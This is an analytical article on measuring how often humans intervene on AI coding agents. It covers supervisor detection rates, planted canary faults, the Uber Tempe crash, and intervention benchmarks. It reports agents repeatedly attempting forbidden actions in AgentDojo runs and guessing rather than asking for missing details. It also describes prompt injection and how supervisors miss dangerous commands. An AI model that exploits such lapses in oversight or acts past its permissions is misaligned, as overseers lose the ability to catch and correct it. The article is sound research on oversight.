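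Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a stricter definition on 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from the first release of SWE-chat. They counted a breakdown between developer and agent only if the developer visibly objected to it. A language model proposed 29,896 candidates, and a second pass rejected nearly half for lack of evidence in the conversation. The remaining breakdowns occurred at a rate of 0.051 per turn for command-line agents, such as Claude Code, and 0.132 per turn for agents built into a code editor.

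The command-line figure is about a ninth of SWE-chat's 46% pushback rate, partly because Tang and colleagues count each breakdown once, however many times the developer complains about it. A developer who writes "still broken" three times about the same problem adds three to SWE-chat's pushback count but one to Tang and colleagues' breakdown count. The 46% rate is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often people have to object, but a poor estimate of how often something new goes wrong.

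SWE-chat also leaves out some of the worst sessions, because the tool never publishes a session if the developer abandons the agent's work entirely. The developers in the dataset are early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository.

### Similar rates, different code

The researchers behind *SWE-chat* also scanned the code before and after each commit (a saved set of changes) for known security weaknesses. They grouped the sessions by who had written the committed code:

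| Who wrote the code | New security findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| The human alone | 0.12 |
| Human and agent together | 0.15 |
| The agent, over 99% of lines | 0.47 |

Code written almost entirely by agents had nearly four times as many security findings per line as code written by people. Yet users in all three groups interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back about equally often, so comparing these rates alone would not reveal the difference in security.

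The size of the difference is less certain. It was about ninefold in the first release of SWE-chat, and a third of the current total comes from a single type of finding, about how projects refer to outside automation scripts. The groups may also contain different kinds of projects. Still, a similar rate of objections is weak evidence of similar code quality, because users can object only to faults they notice.

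### How often the agent asks

The two data sets are fairly close on most measures:

| | Anthropic | *SWE-chat* |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | about 45 seconds | about 20 seconds |
| Length exceeded by one turn in 1,000 | over 45 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Turns that users interrupt | 5% to 9% | 4.5% |
| Questions from the agent | More frequent than interruptions | Less frequent than interruptions |

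The last row shows a real disagreement, since both sets of figures are for Claude Code. Anthropic presents Claude's questions as an important form of oversight. The Stanford researchers conclude from their figures that agents rarely signal uncertainty and leave users to catch errors.

The most likely explanation is that SWE-chat and Anthropic count different things. SWE-chat's example of an agent's question is a call to AskUserQuestion, a tool that presents the user with a set of options. If SWE-chat counted only these calls, it missed every question that Claude wrote as ordinary text, such as "Should I update the tests as well?" at the end of a reply. Anthropic's categories for why Claude stops are broader and seem to include such questions.

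The kind of work may also differ between collections. In SWE-chat, agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written, but in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested, so a collection with more requests for new code would contain more questions. SWE-chat's users also tend to give precise technical instructions, which leave the agent with less to ask about.

Newer models might ask fewer questions. Anthropic's data ends at about the time SWE-chat's begins, so the figures cannot rule this out. But the share of turns with questions stayed fairly stable in SWE-chat from January to September 2026, which is some evidence against a steady decline. The SWE-chat transcripts are public, so anyone could test the first explanation by counting the questions that Claude asked in plain text.

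### Did Claude improve, or did its work get easier?

Between August and December 2025, interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. Anthropic treats these results as evidence that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It also cites the longest turns among all users, which nearly doubled in length between October and January. That increase was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause.

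Anthropic doesn't define an intervention in its post. An earlier study of its staff, Anthropic (2025), found an average of 4.1 human turns per transcript in August 2025, while the later analysis found 5.4 interventions for the same month. If every intervention is a human turn, there can't be more interventions than turns, so either the two analyses used different samples or the 5.4 includes something else, perhaps approvals. If it includes approvals, two fewer permission prompts per session would account for the whole fall, and staff could have achieved that by changing a setting.

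The other difficulty is the *task mix*, meaning the proportions of easy and hard work. Suppose an easy session needs one intervention and a hard one needs eight. If 63% of sessions are hard, the average is

0.63 × 8 + 0.37 × 1 = 5.4

If the hard share drops to 33% and the agent stays exactly the same, the average becomes

0.33 × 8 + 0.67 × 1 = 3.3

These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the published fall without any improvement in the agent. Other combinations reproduce it just as well. In this table, easy sessions always need one intervention:

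| What changed | Hard share | Interventions per hard session | Average | December average if the mix had stayed as in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier work, same agent | 63% → 33% | 8 → 8 | 5.4 → 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Same work, better agent | 63% → 63% | 8 → 4.7 | 5.4 → 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Harder work, better agent | 63% → 75% | 8 → 4.1 | 5.4 → 3.3 | 3.0 |

If the work got harder, the published averages understate the improvement.

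A changing mix of agents is also a problem in practice. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns per turn fell by about 0.12 between February 2025 and April 2026, according to their fitted trend. But command-line sessions, which have the lower rate, were concentrated in the later months. A complete switch from editors to the command line would lower the rate by 0.08 with no change in either kind of agent, so the switch could explain much of the decline, though probably not all of it. Tang and colleagues caution that their trends are confounded by changes in both the models and how people use them.

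The doubled success rate is the best evidence that the fall in interventions at Anthropic wasn't due only to a change in the mix of tasks. The rate covers only hard tasks, so a larger share of easy sessions wouldn't raise it. If Claude succeeded twice as often on these tasks, it probably needed less correction on them too.

That doesn't necessarily follow. Anthropic had Claude judge whether each task succeeded, and a session can succeed because a person stepped in repeatedly. The tasks in the hardest category may also have been easier in December than in August. Anthropic reports that the success rate doubled but doesn't give the rates themselves. The rate could have risen from 40% to 80% or from 10% to 20%, and in the second case most hard sessions would still fail.

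Evidence from the months before and after also makes a shift to easier work less likely. Anthropic compared its staff's use of Claude Code in February and August 2025. Average task complexity, which Claude rated on a five-point scale, rose from 3.2 to 3.8, while human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The share of work that involved building new features grew from 14% to 37%. This trend would have had to reverse sharply for the share of hard tasks to have nearly halved by December.

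The evidence for the later months covers Claude Code's users in general, not just Anthropic's staff. Anthropic estimates that the value of an average session, based on what freelancers charge for similar work, rose by 27% from October 2025 to April 2026. Over the same period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on data analysis and writing doubled to about 20%. More valuable work doesn't always need more help, and if debugging takes more back-and-forth than drafting a document, this shift in tasks would by itself lower the intervention rate.

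Claude probably needed less help with comparable work by December, but the size of the improvement is unknown. Staff may have just been approving fewer actions, and that explanation is harder to dismiss than a switch to easier tasks.

Anthropic could settle the question of task mix with data it appears to have already. It sorted each staff session into one of four levels of complexity to calculate the success rate. For August and December, it could publish the share of sessions at each level and the average number of interventions at that level. Anyone could then work out what December's average would have been with August's mix:

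adjusted December average = sum over the four levels of (August share × December interventions per session)

A result near 5.4 would mean the work had become easier, and a result near or below 3.3 would mean Claude needed less help at the same level of difficulty.

Four levels are still coarse, and staff who joined after August may supervise differently from existing staff. When Anthropic studied how users' expertise affects success, it matched sessions more finely, by type of work, estimated value, month, subject and kind of user. A similar comparison between August and December, limited to people who used Claude Code in both months, would deal with most of these problems. It would also need to report approvals, interruptions and corrections separately, along with the number of actions per session, so that changed settings or shorter sessions wouldn't be mistaken for an improvement in the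 agent.

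## How the supervisor shapes the rate

Two teams can give the same agent the same tasks, count interventions in the same way and still record different rates, because one team's supervisors catch more of its faults. A simple formula separates the agent's contribution from the supervisor's. For interventions per action,

recorded rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

where

- e is the share of the agent's actions that are faults,
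- d is the chance that the supervisor steps in on a fault, and
- f is the chance that she steps in on an action that was fine.

Useful interventions make up e × d of all actions, where e is the share of actions that are faulty and d is the share of faults the supervisor catches. The remaining interventions are needless. The rate leaves out missed faults, which make up e × (1 − d) of all actions. Only e describes the agent, although d also depends on how obvious the agent's faults are.

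### The same agent under different supervisors

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of which are faults, and nobody intervenes needlessly. A distracted supervisor who catches 13.6% of faults steps in about 14 times, while an alert one who catches 89% steps in 89 times. Judged by its intervention rate, the agent looks more than six times as reliable under the distracted supervisor as under the alert one.

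If the distracted supervisor oversaw a worse agent, with 400 faults in 10,000 actions, she would step in about 54 times, still well below the 89 interventions logged for the better agent. A company that compared the two logs would choose the agent with four times as many faults.

Needless interventions can swamp the count even when f is small, because most actions are fine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* contains measured values of d and f for an automated check that approves or blocks actions in place of a person. A quick filter leans toward blocking, and a slower step then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic tried both on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its staff's agents and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Applied to the agent with 100 faults, the results would be:

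| Check | d | f | Faults stopped | Needless stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter only | 0.934 | 0.085 | 93 | 842 | 935 |
| Filter and slower step | 0.83 | 0.004 | 83 | 40 | 123 |

Adding the slower step cuts the number of stops by 87%, although the agent is the same and ten more of its faults get through. About a third of the remaining stops are still unnecessary.

Anyone who knows d and f can work backward from the recorded rate to the agent's faults:

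e = (recorded rate − f) ÷ (d − f)

If d and f are equal, the supervisor is as likely to stop good work as bad, and the rate contains no information about the agent. Hardly anyone knows either number in everyday use.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

The figures of 13.6% and 89% come from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran in either case.

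Testers refused only 143 of the commands, while the automated check blocked 937, including 800 that testers had approved. The check allowed six commands that testers refused, so adding human review of every command would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If testers almost never refused commands needlessly, an agent with a constant fault rate would seem more than three times as reliable late in a session as early in it. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click from the start.

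The experiment has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made the product a default setting. The testers worked in a prepared environment, so none of their own projects were at risk. Knowing it was a study may have made them more careful, or more confident that nothing could go wrong. A developer protecting her own customer database would probably refuse more often than 13.6% of the time. The experiment does show that a person can be present, click on every prompt and still catch very little. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of approving actions, but he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

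Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but a plan covers a whole job, so there is more to disagree with, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for changes. The difference in rejection rates therefore reflects what people are judging as well as how closely they look.

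A refusal rate of 3% provides very little information about the agent. If users catch 13.6% of faults and never refuse a good action, 22% of the actions they review are faulty. If every refusal is needless, the agent might have made no faults.

Changes in the refusal rate are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's earlier post reported a 93% approval rate, so refusals have since fallen from 7% to 3%. Claude may have proposed fewer bad actions, users may have read less carefully, or different actions may have triggered the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, so users have no chance to refuse a bad command, although experienced users partly compensate by interrupting more.

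### Disagreement about what needs an intervention

The formula assumes that someone can say which actions are faults. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) tested whether people agree on when an agent needs help. Three trained annotators read the record of a coding agent that took 56 actions to fix a bug in astronomy software. They followed the same written instructions and marked the points where someone should have told the agent to pause, reconsider or explain what was unclear.

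Three annotators marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, which would give intervention rates from 11% to 27% for the same piece of work. Two annotators agreed on six of the 23 different actions marked, and all three agreed on none. Their agreement score was 0.047, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

The annotators' instructions also affected the rate. One annotator first marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification. Modgil discarded those marks and had the annotator start again with clearer instructions, which stressed that interventions should be rare.

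One agent run and three people are too few to establish how much supervisors disagree in general. The annotators were also reading a finished record, without the pressure of live work. Still, the agent eventually fixed the bug with no help, so it isn't obvious that any of the 23 interventions was necessary. Some might have saved time, and whether that justifies them depends on the supervisor's goal.

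### Why attention fades

Psychologists began to measure lapses of this kind in the 1940s, when Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals. Norman Mackworth had people watch a simulated radar display for two hours. Their accuracy in detecting signals fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

Supervisors also have reason to relax because automated systems are usually right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated system while they did other tasks. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting the system's failures if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. A developer who writes emails while an agent works is more like the people who had other tasks.

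A visible failure can restore a supervisor's attention, but perhaps not for long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some of a coding agent's tasks contained a planted hidden defect, and others contained an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied, although the difference remained after adjusting for each task's difficulty. If the effect is real, interventions will cluster after visible failures even when the faults are evenly spread.

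Skill also matters. Advanced programmers repaired 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they caught the defect (62% compared with 43%), so a supervisor who is checking carefully may look idle in a log.

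The research on automation suggests that d will fall as agents improve, which exaggerates the improvement. Suppose an agent's faults drop from 200 to 100 per 10,000 actions, and its supervisor relaxes and catches 25% of them instead of 50%:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 200 | 100 | −50% |
| Interventions | 100 | 25 | −75% |
| Missed faults | 100 | 75 | −25% |

The intervention rate falls by three quarters, but the number of faults that get through falls by only one quarter.

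### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, uses video from inside the car to reconstruct where the test driver was looking.

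While the car was moving on public roads, the supervisor spent 34% of the time looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five. She started to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system to rely on the driver in emergencies it could not resolve within its braking limits.

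Nobody could have seen the danger from a count of interventions until the last moment. The driver had taken over once, 19 minutes before the crash, within about three seconds of an alert that the system was disengaging. She then switched the automation back on and did not take over again until she turned the wheel just before impact. Those 19 minutes would have improved the car's disengagement rate, even though nobody was reliably watching the road.

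The driver had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Investigators described her distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, which is poor monitoring of an automated system, usually one that seldom fails. They also criticized Uber's supervision of its drivers. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Its cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos.

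When testing resumed, Uber put a second person back in each car. It also installed cameras that alert the driver and report to a supervisor when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. Cameras like these can detect inattention on a drive where nothing goes wrong, which a count of interventions cannot.

### Asking less often

Each permission prompt uses up some of the supervisor's attention, so asking about every action may not be the safest choice. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires with every request, and finds that safety is greatest when the software asks about only some of the agent's actions. The paper did not test this on people.

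Anthropic's figures illustrate how a supervisor could catch more dangerous actions when the software asks her about fewer actions. Suppose a session has 400 actions, with 10 dangerous ones spread evenly through it, and she catches 17% of the dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the software asks about all 400 actions, she catches 0.65 dangerous ones on average. If it asks about only the 40 riskiest, and these include eight of the dangerous ones, she catches 1.36 on average, about twice as many with a tenth of the prompts.

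The benefit depends on the software choosing the right actions to ask about. If the 40 prompts included only three dangerous actions, the supervisor would catch an average of 0.51 of them, fewer than if the software had asked about everything.

The display also affects what supervisors catch. In three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but consequential errors in a long list of steps and summaries. A new design helped them find errors faster. A company could therefore raise its recorded intervention rate just by making mistakes easier to see.

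### Planting known faults

A company can estimate d by planting faults in an agent's work and counting how many its supervisors catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists such planted errors, or *canaries*, among ways to support human oversight. If a supervisor misses them, her employer could give her a break, different work or more training. The paper also warns that a falling rate of disagreement with an agent may mean that the supervisor has become more willing to accept its work. Canaries help to distinguish this from real improvement in the agent. If supervisors catch as many planted faults as before but intervene less on genuine work, the agent has probably improved.

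The calculation takes two steps:

d ≈ planted faults caught ÷ faults planted

genuine faults ≈ genuine faults caught ÷ d

Suppose a supervisor catches 20 of 50 planted faults, so her detection rate, d, is about 0.4. If she catches 12 genuine faults over the same period, the agent probably made about 30, and she missed about 18.

These estimates are rough. With 20 catches out of 50, the 95% interval for d runs from about 26% to 55%, so the number of genuine faults could be from 22 to 45, even before allowing for chance in the 12 genuine catches. To estimate d to within five percentage points, the company would have to plant about 370 faults. Supervisors would spend time on these planted faults, and the company would have to find and remove every one the supervisors missed before it did any damage. Anthropic avoided that danger by changing only the text of the prompt, but this doesn't work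 for a defect in finished code.

Planted faults also have to resemble real ones, because a company that plants only obvious errors will overestimate how many subtle ones its supervisors catch. Dissanayake and colleagues found that some faults are much harder to catch than others, so a single value of d may not mean much.

Planting faults can also change the supervisor's behavior. If she learns that she has just missed one, she may check the next few pieces of work more closely. Frequent planted faults would make the agent seem less reliable than it is, which could keep her more alert than in ordinary work. The company would then measure a higher d than the one that applies after it stops planting faults.

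Mitchell and colleagues note that monitoring supervisors in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the results in performance reviews. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. A supervisor whose bonus depends on catching planted faults could catch all of them by refusing every request. To detect this, the company also has to track how often she refuses actions it knows to be safe, which gives an estimate of f.

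## Tests that give an agent a fixed budget of human help

An intervention rate measured in everyday work depends on the agent, the supervisor and the mix of tasks. A controlled test holds the last two fixed by giving every agent the same tasks and the same source of help. The help usually comes from a fixed rule or from a language model that plays the user, because paying people to help in thousands of runs would be expensive.

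### A budget of approvals

Researchers at Microsoft propose two such measures in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Their concern is *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. Many agents guard against it by asking a person to approve every consequential action. The researchers' software instead tracks which data came from untrusted sources, and asks only about actions that break a security policy. Each request counts as one *human-in-the-loop* (HITL) intervention. For a set of tasks,

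HITL load = total interventions on the tasks the agent completes

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k interventions each ÷ all tasks

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks an agent completes with no help. TCR@∞ is the share it completes with unlimited help, which is the ordinary benchmark score.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It completes four tasks with no interventions, two tasks with one intervention each, one task with two interventions and one task with five. It fails the other two after 32 requests for approval.

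| Interventions allowed per task (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCR@k | 40% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 80% |

One approval per task provides half the benefit that approvals can bring. The curve never passes 80%, because the agent fails the last two tasks however many approvals it gets. The HITL load is 1 + 1 + 2 + 5 = 9.

The 32 requests on the failed tasks don't count. In most failed runs, the researchers saw the agent repeatedly attempt forbidden actions without making progress, and a real person would soon have stopped it. Counting those requests would mostly measure how long the test let the agent continue. But leaving them out lets an agent lower its load by failing. If this agent had also failed the task that took five approvals, its load would have dropped from 9 to 4.

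The main experiment compares two agents that use this kind of tracking. Fides doesn't know the security policies, while Prudentia knows them and plans around them. These are averages over five runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark with tasks in banking, travel and office work:

| Model | TCR@0, Fides → Prudentia | TCR@∞, Fides → Prudentia | HITL load, Fides → Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% → 42.5% | 56.3% → 61.4% | 7.8 → 23.8 |
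| o3-mini | 50.1% → 59.1% | 64.3% → 69.8% | 18.8 → 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% → 59.4% | 75.7% → 73.2% | 36.8 → 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% → 72.7% | 78.9% → 80.0% | 41.3 → 7.3 |

The paper's headline claims are a load up to 1.9 times lower with o4-mini and up to 9 percentage points more tasks completed without help with o3-mini. With GPT-5, the load was more than five times lower. With GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, Prudentia needed more approvals than Fides and completed fewer tasks without help. Planning around a policy seems to help only if the model is good at planning.

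Some of the reduction in load comes from the policy check rather than from planning. With o3-mini, a basic agent that asks about every consequential action completes 62.5% of tasks with a load of 48.2. With the policy check added, the agent asks only about violations and completes the same share of tasks with a load of 32.4.

Prudentia can also ask the person to vouch for a whole document. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, endorsing the email once instead of approving each item reduces the load from 10 to 1. The person's responsibility doesn't shrink in proportion, because one careless endorsement now lets all ten actions through.

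No person took part in these experiments. The researchers ran the tasks without attacks, counted the actions that would have needed approval, and assumed that the person would always approve them. That assumption is reasonable for tasks that ended well. For their security claims, they also assumed that the person would stop any harmful action caused by an attack. Real supervisors are much less reliable. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

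### A budget of questions

Approvals give an agent permission but no information. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, test whether agents ask for information they lack. They took coding and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five essential details in each, such as how short a "quick" pit stop has to be. The agent can recover a detail only by asking a simulated person, who answers if the question is on target and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The score combines two shares:

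- *precision*, the share of the agent's questions that are relevant, and
- *recall*, the share of the gaps that its questions resolve.

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, four of them relevant, has 80% recall but 8% precision, and scores 14.5%.

With every detail supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three tries. When it had to ask for missing details, it solved 39.3%, the best result of the four models. GPT-5.3-Codex resolved only 14% of the missing details and solved 5.3% of the tasks, though newer models may do better. A count of agent-initiated stops would make GPT-5.3-Codex look reliable, because it mostly guessed instead of asking.

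*JarvisBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to a single piece of help. In its tasks, a decision that belongs to the user becomes clear only after the agent has started, and one short intervention can significantly improve the result.

### Real sessions with a simulated user

Most help with coding takes the form of corrections, which are harder to standardize. A developer's messages respond to what one particular agent did, so nobody can simply resend them to another agent. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore have a language model play the developer. They turned 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions into repeatable tasks, 48 of which came from *SWE-chat*.

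After each turn, the simulated user receives a summary of what the agent did, what the original developer wanted, and the circumstances that prompted each of the developer's messages. By default it stays silent and the agent carries on. It can also ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or tell the agent to check something. A second model then labels its messages, and each run receives a score:

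User Correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges

In a correction, the human says that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track, while in a nudge they only hint at it. New requirements and neutral questions don't count. Unlike HITL load, the score includes failed tasks, so an agent can't improve it just by failing the hard ones.

Each model attempted every task twice:

| Model | Runs that solved the task | User Correction per run |
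|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

Better models received less correction, with a correlation of −0.92, but much of that correlation comes from the strongest and weakest models. Among the four models that solved between 52% and 58% of tasks, the two better ones received slightly more correction than the other two. The score can be used to distinguish a strong agent from a weak one, but probably not to distinguish two agents of similar ability.

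All of this depends on how closely the simulated user resembles the real one. For six of the seven models, the simulated user expressed 72% to 74% of the original developer's requests. The small spread suggests that none of these six got a much easier user than the others. Four annotators compared simulated sessions with real ones and mistook the simulated session for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

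Kim and colleagues are more critical of the simulated user. They used a language model to compare its next message with what the real developer wrote, and the similarity was rated 51.3 out of 100. In 96.1% of replays, the simulated user at some point accepted the agent's work or told it to continue. This may be partly by design, since the simulated user stays silent by default, but it often happened when an agent left the recorded path and no prepared message fitted.

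Kim and colleagues then ran a more demanding test with two versions of an agent, one told to repeat the actions that real users had objected to and one told to avoid them. The careful version should have scored better on success adjusted for the user's burden. With the simulated user from *SWE-Together*, the careful version won 55.6% of comparisons, which could easily be chance. With their own simulated user, it won 66.3%. They have an interest in that comparison, but it is fair to ask whether any such test scores the careful version higher. If avoiding mistakes doesn't reliably improve an agent's score, small differences in score between agents mean little.

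### The same run with and without an intervention

Neither approach can show whether a particular intervention was necessary. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) determines this by running the same work with and without the intervention. Its agents handle refunds, cancellations and stock in a simulated online shop, which the software can restore exactly to any earlier moment. Canale and Soulis replace one of the agent's actions and let it continue alone five times. They then return to the same point, let the agent take its original action, and have it continue another five times.

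effect of an intervention = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

In one run, an agent failed because it sent a customer an incomplete email. Replacing that email with a better one raised the success rate from one in five replays to five in five, an effect of +80 percentage points. Another proposed intervention, which changed a refund made one step earlier, lowered the success rate from three in five replays to none, an effect of −60 points.

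Other AI models acted as supervisors in the live test. They followed 87 recorded runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success, without knowing which were which. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it, but could intervene only once per run.

net score = effect − 5 points for intervening

A supervisor that misses a fault scores zero on that run. A needless intervention costs five points plus any damage it does.

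| Supervisor | Interventions on 62 failing runs | Average effect on failing runs | Interventions on 25 succeeding runs | Net score, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | +45.5 | 2 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | +43.5 | 3 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | +35.5 | 1 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | +32.9 | 8 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | +30.6 | 3 | +18.1 |

Three supervisors stepped in on every failing run, but some helped much more than others. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. It was much better at explaining failures than at preventing them. When Canale and Soulis showed it the same 62 runs in full and told it that they had failed, its proposed fixes had an average effect of +45.2.

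Unlike Waymo's replays of driving takeovers, this test also covers runs where the supervisor never stepped in, and the simulated shop behaves the same way each time.

However, 71% of the runs were going to fail, which is unrealistic. If only 10 of 1,000 runs were going to fail and GPT-6 Luna still intervened on 32% of the good ones, it would make about 317 needless interventions to catch those ten. The agents were also small models, and Canale and Soulis kept only failures that recurred when the agent tried again, so the results may not apply to a strong agent's occasional failures.

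### How much help an agent needs to pass

Feng and colleagues propose an *assisted evaluation* that measures how much help an agent needs to reach a required level of success, whereas TCR@k measures its success with a fixed amount of help. An evaluator chooses a pass mark and runs the agent with no user involvement. If the agent falls short, the user may approve or reject its actions in the next round. Later rounds, if needed, let the user give advice and preferences, then share the work, and finally direct it. The round in which the agent passes determines its level of autonomy.

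With a pass mark of 80%, an agent that scores 55% alone, 70% with approvals and 84% with advice would rank at level 3 of 5, where the user acts as a consultant. Testing an agent at the lowest level would take five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and moving up or down from there.

They report no results, but the Microsoft figures can illustrate the idea for approvals. With GPT-5, Prudentia needs a budget of one approval per task to complete 75% of the AgentDojo tasks, and Fides needs three. The basic agent completes only 72.3% even with unlimited approvals.

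The proposal is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A more capable model would pass with less help and be rated a level higher, even if its developer hadn't changed when it consults the user. The result also depends on what an agent does when nobody answers, since one that stops and waits will fail the first round, while one that guesses may pass.

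### Stakes, users and long runs

Nobody loses money or data in these tests, and the choice of tasks may also exclude risky work. Wu and colleagues rejected sessions whose main purpose depended on deployments, private credentials or live services, because they couldn't safely reproduce such sessions on a local machine. Interventions are most likely to prevent serious damage in those sessions. The simulated user in their test also can't interrupt a turn or edit a file, which are two common ways developers intervene.

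Agents can also succeed more often with simulated users than with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people took the place of the simulated customer in 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, which volunteered more information and complained less. The people were still playing a role, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the gap may differ in coding. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user.

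A fixed user may not resemble the person choosing an agent. Kim and colleagues asked 16 developers to rank three agents, then showed them simulated replays of their own sessions with each agent. Fourteen developers changed their rankings.

Fair comparisons need many runs, so each run has to be short. Testing seven models twice on each of 109 tasks takes 1,526 runs, and the tasks in *SWE-Together* took between 11 and 39 minutes on average, depending on the model. Researchers are unlikely to repeat a ten-week research project a dozen times with each agent, so intervention counts for work of that length come from projects run only once.

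## Self-reported rates and undisclosed human help

Anyone can rerun a controlled test, but usually only the company that sells an agent has the records of the agent's everyday work. Anthropic's internal data is the source for the drop from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session, and in California each self-driving car company decided for itself which takeovers were necessary for safety.

Suppose an agent books 1,000 trips in a month and people have to help with 200 of them, a rate of 20%. The company can report a much lower figure without changing the agent:

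| What the company does | Example | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Narrows the definition | Ignores help that took less than a minute, which leaves 80 trips | 8% |
| Chooses the users | Reports only on business travelers, who needed help with 30 of 500 trips | 6% |
| Moves the help | Pays contractors to fix 150 of the bookings and counts only its own staff | 5% |
| Publishes selectively | Announces the rate in a quiet month, when it drops to 14%, and stays silent during the holidays | 14% |

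US authorities have brought cases over figures like these against one company and against the founder of another.

### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation, a California company, sold restaurants a system called Presto Voice that took spoken orders at drive-throughs. Between November 2021 and January 2023, the company told investors that the system completed at least 95% of orders without intervention. It used the terms "non-intervention" rate and "automated order completion" rate interchangeably for this figure.

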